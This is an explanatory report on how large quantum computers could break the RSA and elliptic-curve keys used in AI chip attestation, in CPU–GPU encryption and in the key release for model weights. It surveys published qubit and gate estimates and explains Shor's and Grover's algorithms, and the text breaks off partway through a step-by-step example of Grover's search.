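# Quantum threats to the cryptography behind AI chip attestation and AI security

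## Which cryptographic keys do AI chips and model weights depend on?

Public-key cryptography gives each party two matching keys, a public one that anyone may see and a private one that only the owner holds. Most of it today uses RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both methods by running Shor's 1994 algorithm. AI hardware relies heavily on both methods. The processors that train and run large AI models use them to check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware and to produce signed reports identifying themselves and the software they started. They also use them to agree on secret keys that encrypt model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, on the way into the chip. Several proposals for governing AI, such as usage licences and off-switches built into chips, would depend on the same kinds of key.

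The harm an attacker with a quantum computer could do to an AI chip depends on which of these keys they break. Some keys protect secrets, others prove identity, and a few are built into the silicon, so nobody can replace them.

### The basic tools

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key that both sides share. The standard algorithm is AES, usually with a key of 128 or 256 bits. AES is fast, so it protects nearly all bulk data, including model weights, in transit and in storage. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use a variant called AES-GCM, which attaches a short tag to each message that lets the receiver detect tampering. The same shared key creates and checks the tag, so the tag cannot prove to an outsider which side created it, and Shor's algorithm does not apply to it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) loosely calls this tag a digital signature.

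A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, without using a key. SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses widely, produces a 48-byte fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature is a value made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key. In RSA, the public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The signer hashes the message, pads the hash to a standard format, raises it to a secret exponent *d* and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. The checker undoes the exponentiation with a public exponent *e*. Anyone who could factor *n* could work out *d* and sign as the owner. In elliptic-curve schemes, the private key is a number *k* and the public key is the point *kG*, the result of adding *k* copies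 of a fixed public point *G* using the curve's addition rule. Ordinary computers can easily compute *kG* from *k* but cannot feasibly recover *k* from *kG*. ECDSA is the usual signature scheme of this type, and P-384 is one of its standard curves.

Key exchange lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a channel that others can monitor. In the elliptic-curve version of the Diffie–Hellman method, one side picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, while the other picks *b* and sends *bG*. Both can then compute *abG*, the shared secret. A listener who has both messages still needs *a* or *b* to compute it, and finding either number from the messages is the same hard problem as before.

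A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form chains in which one authority vouches for a device, a higher authority vouches for that one, and so on up to a root whose public key is already known to whoever checks the chain.

Key wrapping combines symmetric and public-key encryption. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, far too much for slow public-key methods. So the owner encrypts the weights under a random AES key (the data key), then encrypts only that key, perhaps 32 bytes, under the recipient's public key. The wrapped key can be stored with the encrypted weights. The weights are only as safe as the wrapping, because anyone who obtains the recipient's private key can recover the data key and decrypt them.

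### From the factory to the first boot

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its chips with the H100, the first GPU of its Hopper generation. This feature uses hardware isolation to hide data and weights from the machine's operator while they are in use. Red Hat (2026) lists it on Hopper and the newer Blackwell GPUs, with the Rubin generation to follow. NVIDIA keeps much of the design closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) set out to reconstruct it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added monitoring code to the open parts of the H100's driver, intercepted the driver's exchanges with the chip and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

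During manufacturing, NVIDIA writes a unique elliptic-curve device identity key into each GPU's fuses, which are on-chip elements that hold their value permanently. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read the private half of the key. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the public half.

When the chip powers on, it goes through secure boot, in which each stage of software runs only if its signature is valid. A small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only code inside the GPU, which is the root of trust that the later checks depend on. That code authenticates the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller also authenticates it. The FSP then checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the piece after it.

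This step uses RSA, although the chip uses ECDSA on P-384 elsewhere. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists what the driver sends on Hopper and Blackwell: the firmware's location in memory, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and an RSA signature. The driver code from NVIDIA (2026) reserves 384 bytes (3,072 bits) each for the key and the signature. An attacker could supply both the firmware and the public key, so chips normally check the key against a hash of the genuine one, stored in fuses or read-only memory. On NVIDIA's GPUs, any such check happens inside closed firmware.

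Secure boot stops bad software but leaves no evidence for outsiders. To provide that evidence, the GPU also hashes each component before running it and stores the hashes, known as measurements, without blocking anything. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) calls this measured boot. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. Different firmware should therefore give a different attestation key.

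### The encrypted link between CPU and GPU

A GPU runs computations for a program on an ordinary processor, the CPU. In confidential mode, that program runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. This encryption does not cover the PCIe connection between the two chips, and engineers routinely attach analysers to it to record all the traffic.

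The driver and the GPU begin with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, following an industry protocol called SPDM. They use the resulting shared secret to encrypt their later communication with 256-bit AES-GCM. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, all derived from that one secret. The keys cover commands, error messages and data, mostly with separate keys for each direction.

In the driver's published source code, NVIDIA's *libspdm_ec.c* (2022) contains elliptic-curve key agreement and ECDSA verification. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module* (2022) hard-codes the only supported set of algorithms. The module allows Diffie–Hellman sessions but not sessions based on a key that both sides already share, so there is no purely symmetric fallback. It also replaces the protocol's own certificate check with a stub that always succeeds, and leaves the real check to separate verification software. An encrypted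 channel can therefore exist before anyone has verified that the other end is a genuine GPU.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between GPUs over the NVLink connection, which Hopper leaves unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The slowdown from confidential computing is now small enough for routine use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs.

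### The challenge and the signed report

Remote attestation lets a distant party, or software acting for it, verify whether a chip is genuine. The verifier receives a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it started. On an H100, the check works as follows.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once. As D'Onghia and Lioy explain, without it an attacker could send back an old report from before the system was compromised.
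2. The verifier collects five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the device identity come from the GPU, and the driver supplies the three above them. It swaps the root for its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The GPU returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and firmware.
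4. The verifier downloads reference measurements for those versions from NVIDIA, checks the signatures on them through a second certificate chain, and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and programs can run.

These signatures probably use the P-384 curve. The driver code uses ECDSA without specifying a curve, but NVIDIA (2025) lists P-384 with SHA-384 for attestation of its network cards, which use the same SPDM protocol. The exact curve matters less for quantum attacks than the use of elliptic-curve cryptography, since Shor's algorithm works against all the standard curves.

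An attacker with the private half of one GPU's attestation key could forge reports from that GPU, and one with the root private key could forge a whole certificate chain for a chip that does not exist. The verifier can reject a false root by checking it against its own copy of the root certificate, but this check does not help once someone has calculated the true root's private key.

### The CPU's own report

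Weights pass through the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so a secure GPU does little to protect them if the CPU is compromised. NVIDIA's scheme therefore requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU produces its own attestation report.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's test of TDX and H100s on Google's cloud, describes the keys on the Intel side. Intel fuses two secrets into each processor, a root provisioning key and a root seal key, and keeps a copy of only the provisioning key. Both are stored in the chip encrypted with a 128-bit AES key that all processors of the same design share. The virtual machine first generates a local report containing its measurements and 64 bytes that it chooses, typically a nonce or a hash. The quoting enclave, a protected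 program outside the virtual machine, then derives an elliptic-curve attestation key from the root seal key and signs the report with it, producing a quote. A platform certification key certifies the attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects the platform certification key to Intel's root.

CENSUS warns that Intel has access to the private platform certification key and could use it to certify attestation keys again, so customers should inspect the measurements themselves and not rely on the service's verdict alone. A quantum attacker who calculated that private key from the public key could also certify attestation keys.

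AMD's version, SEV-SNP, works in much the same way. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) presents a Microsoft Azure design in which AMD's security processor attests to the virtual machine's firmware, including a software security module that stores measurements. An agent can add the GPU's measurements to that module, so that one body of evidence covers both chips. A service from Intel instead verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns NVIDIA's signed answer inside its own. This is easier for the customer, but it adds two more signing keys that must remain secure.

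### Releasing the key to the weights

Up to this point, the machine has been unable to read the weights because they are encrypted and it doesn't have the data key. The owner keeps that key in a key service, which releases it only to a machine that passes attestation.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a system of this sort with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H200. The user first attests the key service, then gives it a policy stating which measurements are acceptable. The virtual machine starts, has the GPU attested, and sends the service both its own report and the GPU's. If both pass, the service issues a signing key to a module in the virtual machine's operating system. The module hashes the running AI application, signs the hash and sends it to the service, which only then releases the decryption keys. Because an administrator of the cluster software can open a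 session inside a confidential virtual machine, the service releases the keys to the attested application rather than to the whole machine, so that the administrator can't get them.

The key service can wrap the data key for delivery to the virtual machine. In a common arrangement, the virtual machine creates a fresh key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the free field of its CPU report. The key service can then confirm that the public key belongs to the machine it has just checked, and it uses that key to wrap the data key. The usual alternative is an ordinary encrypted network connection, which also normally starts with a key exchange.

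### The keys side by side

The table covers an H100 with an Intel CPU. On an AMD server, AMD's keys take the place of Intel's.

| Key | Who holds it | What it protects | Algorithm | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | Which firmware the GPU will run | RSA-3072 with SHA-384 | Read-only boot code cannot; later checks perhaps, by signed update |
| GPU device identity key | The GPU, in fuses | The chip's identity | Elliptic curve, probably P-384 | No |
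| GPU attestation key | The GPU, which derives it at boot | The attestation report | Elliptic curve, probably P-384 | The value changes with firmware; the fused secret beneath it does not |
| NVIDIA's certificate keys | NVIDIA | Certificates and reference measurements | Public-key signature, probably ECDSA | Yes, but verifiers need the new root |
| CPU–GPU session keys | Driver and GPU, until reset | Weights, data and commands on the link | Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, then AES-256-GCM | New in every session; a new exchange method needs support at both ends |
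| Intel root provisioning key | The CPU, in fuses; Intel keeps a copy | Intel's provisioning of the processor | Fused secret, stored under AES-128 | No |
| Intel root seal key | The CPU alone, in fuses | Derived keys, including the attestation key | Fused secret, stored under AES-128 | No |
| Intel attestation key | The quoting enclave | The CPU's quote | Elliptic curve | Derived in software, from a fixed secret |
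| Intel platform certification key | Specific to each processor; accessible to Intel | The certificate for the attestation key | Public-key signature | Intel can issue new certificates; the fused keys stay |
| Data key for the weights | The owner's key service | Stored model weights | AES, commonly 256-bit | Yes, by encrypting the weights again |
| Wrapping key pair | The receiving machine or key service | The data key in storage or transit | RSA or elliptic curve | Yes, in software |

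### Loss of secrecy and forgery

Breaking a key exchange exposes secrets, including old ones. Suppose someone with access to a server records the opening exchange on the PCIe link today, along with the encrypted weights that follow. Years later, they use a quantum computer to recover *a* from *aG*, compute the shared secret, derive the session keys and decrypt the weights. The GPU destroys its session keys at reset, which protects them from someone who steals the chip afterwards, but the attacker can still recalculate them from the recording. Wrapped keys carry the same risk, and breaking one long-lived private key may expose every file ever encrypted to it.

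An attacker who breaks a signature scheme can forge signatures only from that day on. An attestation report forged in 2035 cannot change what a verifier accepted in 2026. D'Onghia and Lioy write that attackers can also harvest signatures and attack them retroactively. This is a reasonable concern for keys that devices will still accept years from now, such as the RSA key a GPU uses to check its firmware. It applies much less to attestation reports, because the next challenge will contain a different nonce. Signature schemes therefore need to be replaced by the day an attacker could first forge signatures, while key exchange needs to be replaced earlier, by as many years as the data has to stay secret.

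An attacker can still steal weights through forgery. After breaking the CPU and GPU vendors' signing keys, the attacker could answer a key service's challenge from an ordinary computer, using forged certificates and the expected measurements. The service would accept the answer and send the data key. The attacker would need a copy of the encrypted weights and a key service that still accepts the old signatures, but no recording from years before.

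## How would a quantum computer break RSA and elliptic-curve keys, and how large must it be?

Every attack in the previous section starts by recovering a private key from a public one, either by factoring *n* in RSA or by finding *k* from *kG* in elliptic-curve schemes. The mathematician Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm solves both problems, and its outline has hardly changed since. A machine that can run it on keys of the sizes in use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC.

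The estimated size of that machine has fallen since 2019, when the leading estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The main designs published in 2026 need between about 10,000 and 500,000 qubits, depending on the key and on how much their designers assume about hardware that nobody has built.

### Factoring as a search for a period

Let *N* be the RSA number to factor (written *n* above), and let *a* be a number that shares no factor with *N*. The remainders of *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on after division by *N* eventually reach 1 and then repeat. The length of the repeating block is the period, *r*.

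Take *N* = 15 and *a* = 7. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the period is 4. This means that 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It is also a difference of two squares, so it splits:

7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50

Since 15 divides the product but neither 48 nor 50, each is divisible by one of 15's two prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Euclid's algorithm finds such divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

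Some choices of *a* fail. With *a* = 14 the period is 2, and 14 + 1 is 15 itself, which gives no new factor. An odd period also fails, because half of it is not a whole number. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random *a* works at least half the time, so a few tries are usually enough.

An ordinary computer can do every step except finding *r*. For a 2,048-bit key, *N* has 617 digits and the period *r* can have almost as many, so nobody could list remainders until a 1 appeared.

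### How the quantum computer finds the period

A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, each with a complex number called an amplitude. Eight qubits can hold a superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 255. Measuring them gives only one of those numbers, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and wipes out the rest. A quantum computer therefore can't just try every answer and read off the right one. Shor's algorithm makes the amplitudes of unhelpful outcomes cancel. For 15 and 7, it works as follows.

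1. The computer puts eight qubits into an equal superposition of every exponent *x* from 0 to 255.
2. In a second set of qubits, it calculates the remainder of 7ˣ for all those exponents together. Suppose a measurement of the second set gives 4. The first set then holds only the exponents that leave a remainder of 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. Their spacing is the period, but measuring them now would return just one at random, say 102, and one number has no spacing.
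3. The computer applies a quantum Fourier transform to the first set. The result depends on the spacing of the exponents and not on where they start. Each of the 64 remaining exponents contributes a small arrow to every possible outcome. For the outcomes 0, 64, 128 and 192 the arrows line up and add. For every other outcome they spread evenly around a circle and cancel.
4. An ordinary computer divides the measured number by 256, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. The denominator of 1/4 or 3/4 is the period. An outcome of 1/2 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out because 7² leaves 4 and not 1. An outcome of 0 is useless. Half the runs therefore succeed, and the attacker repeats the others.

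With real keys, the period almost never divides the register size exactly, so the measured number is only close to an ideal value. A classical procedure called continued fractions then finds the simplest fraction nearby. For this to work, Shor's original version requires about twice as many exponent qubits as *N* has bits.

The second step takes nearly all the computation. The computer calculates the power by multiplying by *a*, *a*², *a*⁴, *a*⁸ and so on, with one qubit of the exponent switching each multiplication on or off. Arithmetic on a superposition has to be reversible, and its most demanding basic operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long an attack takes. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimates that an attack needs 6.5 billion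 of them for a 2,048-bit key and 40 billion for a 4,096-bit key. Doubling the key length therefore multiplies the work by only about six, so longer RSA keys would not solve the problem.

### What changes for elliptic curves

For an elliptic-curve public key *Q* = *kG*, where *k* is the private key, the computer calculates the point *uG* + *vQ* for integers *u* and *v*. Because *Q* is *kG*, this equals (*u* + *vk*)*G*. Raising *u* by *k* and lowering *v* by 1 does not change the point, so the function has the two-part period (*k*, −1), which contains the private key.

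After a Fourier transform on both exponents, the measurement gives a pair of numbers whose ratio is *k*, in arithmetic that wraps around at the number of points in the group. In a toy group of 7 points with *k* = 3, the pair might be 2 and 6. A single measurement yields the key more than half the time, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). Gidney's RSA attack needs about nine runs on average because it uses a shorter exponent to save qubits.

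For elliptic-curve keys, the quantum computer adds points on the curve instead of multiplying numbers. Recent circuits handle 16 bits of the exponent at a time by looking up one of 65,536 precomputed points in a table and adding it to the running total. Schrottenloher counts 28 such additions for a 256-bit curve. Each requires division modulo a large prime, which accounts for most of the computation.

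Elliptic-curve keys can be shorter than RSA keys because the best known attacks on ordinary computers are much slower against curves. Shor's algorithm is fast against both, so the shorter keys are easier for a quantum computer to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026), estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, roughly a hundredth of Gidney's figure for RSA-2048. The estimate is for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. P-256, which belongs to the same family as the P-384 curve in NVIDIA's chips, has the same key length as secp256k1 but uses a prime of a different form.

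The mathematics of the attacks is settled. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 in a language that lets a computer check the proofs. The remaining uncertainty is about the quantum computer needed to run them.

### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds of noisy ones

Most estimates assume that one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong. At that rate, a calculation with billions of steps would fail almost immediately, so the machine needs error correction, which encodes one reliable logical qubit in many noisy physical ones.

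The best-understood method is the surface code, which places data qubits on a flat grid with check qubits between them. In each cycle, every check qubit measures whether the parity of up to four neighbouring data qubits is even or odd, without revealing their individual values. An error changes the parity of the checks around it, and a program called a decoder uses the pattern of changes to work out which qubit probably failed. The code's distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a surface-code patch as 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If the physical error rate is below the surface code's threshold of about 1%, each increase in distance cuts the logical error rate by a constant factor. Above the threshold, adding qubits increases the logical error rate.

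Gidney's paper shows how this turns into a number of qubits. One run involves up to 1,600 logical qubits for 12 hours, with a million correction cycles per second. That gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail. To finish without a fault 93% of the time, the machine needs a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per cycle, which takes a distance of 25. With some spacing between patches, each active logical qubit then uses 1,352 physical qubits. Idle ones can sit in a denser arrangement of 430 each. The total is:

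- 1,280 idle logical qubits × 430 = 550,400
- 131 active logical qubits × 1,352 = 177,112
- a computing area the size of 126 active qubits = 170,352

This adds up to 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million. The computing area is mainly for performing Toffoli gates. The surface code cannot perform these directly, so the machine prepares "magic states" in small factories and uses them up one gate at a time.

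### The estimates so far

Several companies have published designs that depart from Google's flat grid. Webster and colleagues work at Iceberg Quantum in Sydney. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and the Californian start-up Oratomic, proposes a machine made of single atoms held by laser beams. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) comes from IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions. Pappalardo and most of Pappalardo's co-authors work at Alice & Bob, a Paris company developing "cat qubits". The starting point for comparison is Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019).

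| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, links to neighbours only, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle, longer links between qubits |
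| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | secp256k1 | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | Movable atoms, 0.07% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, faster version | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle, many logical gates in parallel |
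| Cain and colleagues, faster version | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | The same |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | secp256k1 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | Trapped ions, 0.01% errors, 200-microsecond operations |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | secp256k1 | 29,588 | About 1 hour | The same |

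### Savings from better algorithms

The estimate fell from 20 million qubits to under a million with no change in the assumed hardware. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four to better logical circuits and the rest to a more efficient physical layout.

The reduction in logical qubits came from an idea by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Schrottenloher. Earlier circuits had to hold a number as long as *N* in qubits throughout the calculation, and Gidney and Ekerå's version used about three logical qubits for each bit of the key. The newer method calculates remainders modulo thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, and adds up only the leading digits of the result. The answer is slightly wrong, but it still repeats with nearly the right period, which is good enough. The original method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, with 1,399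 logical qubits. His layout also saved physical qubits by storing idle qubits densely and using smaller magic-state factories. The attack takes longer on this smaller machine, five days instead of eight hours.

Elliptic-curve circuits improved later and faster. A 2017 estimate for attacking a 256-bit key was 2,330 logical qubits and 130 billion Toffoli gates, according to *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026), an analysis on PostQuantum.com. One of Google's two circuits needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Google withheld both circuits, but by June Schrottenloher had published his own, with slightly more qubits and fewer gates. By September IonQ had reached 39 million gates with 1,457 logical qubits, over 3,000 times fewer gates than the 2017 estimate. This reduction would help an attacker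 on any kind of quantum hardware.

Attackers can also split the calculation. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replace one long run with 102 shorter ones, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Each run reveals a few bits of the key, and an ordinary computer combines them. In simulation, the method recovered the key in all 563 trials. Shorter runs tolerate a higher logical error rate, so weaker error correction would suffice, but the total work is nearly nine times that of three attempts with IonQ's circuit. Guang and colleagues prove that runs that are too short reveal almost nothing about the key, and that under their limits on total work, splitting alone could shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of their 3.87-fold reduction came from more efficient arithmetic.

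### Savings from bolder hardware

Three of the RSA-2048 designs in the table run essentially the same algorithm but need very different numbers of physical qubits. Gidney uses 1,399 logical qubits and about 900,000 physical qubits, while Pappalardo and colleagues use 1,433 logical qubits and about 23,000 physical qubits. Webster and colleagues adapt Gidney's method and need just under 100,000 physical qubits. The differences come almost entirely from the error-correcting codes and the hardware needed to run them. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut his total by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. The later designs all changed those assumptions, so they don't contradict him.

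Webster and colleagues keep the error rate and cycle time but don't restrict the qubits to a flat grid. They use quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, in which one block of physical qubits protects many logical qubits together. The error checks in these codes must connect qubits that are far apart. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit needs ten links, in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat surface, and that the codes lack thorough simulations and efficient decoders. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build. Google is building grids of this kind, so it has a stake in the answer, but nobody has demonstrated a working chip with ten links per qubit.

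Atoms suit these codes better because lasers can move them next to each other during a calculation. The largest code proposed by Cain and colleagues stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, whereas Gidney's layout uses over a thousand physical qubits for each active logical qubit. The smaller atom-based designs are slow because they run Toffoli gates one after another. In the 11,961-atom design, each gate takes about a quarter of a second for elliptic curves. For RSA-2048, a similar design with 13,255 atoms runs its gates about twice as fast, but would still take some 27 years to run the 6.5 billion gates needed. The faster designs run many gates in parallel. The often-quoted figure of 10,000 atoms refers to the small designs, and the figure of 10 days refers to the fast ones. In Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Maria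 Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits, who was not involved in the work, said that laboratories have separately demonstrated most of what the small version needs, while the fast version is more speculative.

IonQ's design depends on an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of what Google assumes. IonQ has measured such a rate, but only on two ions. According to PostQuantum.com's analysis, if the rate rose to 0.015%, the IonQ paper's conservative formula would give an 89% chance of memory failure during a run. A larger code would fix this but require more ions. Even at 0.01%, Häner and colleagues expect an attempt to succeed 63% of the time, so a key would take about 41 days on average.

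Qubits suffer bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which disturb the relation between the two amplitudes. Alice & Bob's approach tries to prevent bit flips in the hardware by using cat qubits. A cat qubit stores its state in a microwave field, and adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code only has to correct phase flips and can be far smaller. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits if bit flips were about 100 years apart, which they concede is far beyond anything measured so far. The approach doesn't depend wholly on that assumption, because even with one bit flip an hour they estimate about 45,000 qubits, a twentieth of Gidney's total.

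### Imperfect chips

Even the cautious estimates assume better hardware than laboratories usually have. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) reports a median two-qubit error rate of about 0.4% across leading superconducting processors, four times the value that estimates usually assume. The surface code's overhead rises steeply as error rates approach the threshold, so a fourfold difference increases it substantially.

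Real chips also have dead qubits and links, but Gidney's million-qubit figure assumes a perfect lattice, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. A dead qubit or link disables the parity checks that rely on it, so errors there can build up undetected. *Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (2026) measures the effect on the distance of an IBM qLDPC code with 144 data qubits, 144 check qubits and 864 links between them. With the standard order of operations, a perfect chip has a guaranteed distance of 10. One dead check lowers it to 9 in half of the possible positions. With eight dead checks, 39% of chips have a distance of 8 or less. A better order of operations recovers part of the loss. A perfect chip then reaches 11, and 84% of chips with four dead checks still reach 10.

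Builders can compensate for defects with larger codes. For example, if defects reduced the distance of each of Gidney's active patches by two, restoring it would take 1,568 physical qubits per patch instead of 1,352, or 16% more. Scattered defects at that level would make a million-qubit machine more expensive but wouldn't rule it out. The designs with 10,000 to 20,000 qubits have less room for defects, since each block holds many logical qubits and one fault can weaken them all.

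### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers by speed. Superconducting, photonic and silicon machines are fast-clock, with error-correction cycles of about a microsecond. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines are slow-clock, because moving and measuring atoms takes 100 to 1,000 times longer.

On a fast-clock machine, the time the control electronics take to react to a measurement limits the speed of the calculation. Google assumes this reaction time is 10 microseconds. If each Toffoli gate takes 1.5 times as long, or 15 microseconds, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. The first half of the calculation uses only the curve's published constants, so an attacker can do it in advance. Once the target's public key appears, the second half takes 9 to 12 minutes.

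Quantum computers with slow clocks can make up some of the lost speed by running more hardware in parallel, but this takes many more qubits. Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine with a 1-millisecond cycle and a 0.1% error rate would need 9.5 million qubits to factor RSA-2048 in a month, about a hundred times as many as one with a 1-microsecond cycle.

For AI chips, the difference in speed affects which keys are worth attacking. A GPU's fused identity key lasts as long as the chip, and a manufacturer's root certificate key may last for many years, so an attacker has time to spend 41 days on either. Session keys are poorer targets because every session between a CPU and a GPU starts with a new key exchange, and IonQ's machine would recover about nine keys a year. At that rate, an attacker could decrypt recorded sessions but would have to choose them carefully. A fast-clock machine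 could break dozens of keys a day.

### The keys in an AI chip

None of these estimates covers P-384, the curve that NVIDIA's chips appear to use for attestation. Google's published results stop at 256 bits, but its circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the curve, which extrapolates to about 1,730 for P-384 (4.5 × 384). Schrottenloher's formula gives a similar figure of about 1,670 plus a smaller correction term.

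The number of gates grows faster, roughly with the cube of the key length, because the number of gates per point addition grows with the square of the key length and the number of additions grows in proportion to it. Going from 256 to 384 bits therefore multiplies the total by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Schrottenloher's low-qubit circuit for an arbitrary 256-bit prime takes about 106 million Toffoli gates. His matching circuit for Bitcoin's curve takes about 72 million because it exploits the special form of that curve's prime. Scaling the 106 million figure to 384 bits gives about 360 million gates. At Google's speed, the attack would take about an hour and a half. If physical qubits grew in line with logical ones, it would need a little over 700,000 physical qubits.

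The 3,072-bit RSA key that protects GPU firmware is harder to break than a P-384 key. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA at this length takes 2,043 logical qubits and 19 billion Toffoli gates, about fifty times as many gates as for P-384. Extending his layout and timing to this length gives roughly 1.2 million physical qubits and a running time of two weeks. On a superconducting grid, a machine might therefore be able to forge an H100's attestation reports before a larger one could forge its firmware. On cat qubits, the two attacks would differ mainly in running time, since Alice & Bob's designs for RSA and elliptic curves are similar in size.

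## Does symmetric encryption of stored model weights stay secure?

Model weights encrypted with AES stay secure against quantum computers, unless the owner has protected the AES key with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Shor's algorithm breaks both of those by finding a hidden period in their mathematics, but nobody has found a period to exploit in AES. The best known quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, which speeds up the search for the key. Even on assumptions that favor the attacker, one quantum computer would need hundreds of thousands of years to find a 128-bit key this way, and NVIDIA's GPUs use 256-bit keys.

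### How Grover's search finds a key

*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) gives the example of a phone directory with *N* names in random order. Anyone looking for a particular number has to check half the entries to have an even chance of finding it. Grover's algorithm needs only about (π/4)√*N* steps.

To attack AES, the attacker searches through keys instead of names. They need a short piece of known text, such as the standard header at the start of a weights file, and its encrypted form. With only four possible keys, the search works like this.

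1. The computer puts its qubits into an equal superposition of all four keys, each with an amplitude of 1/2.
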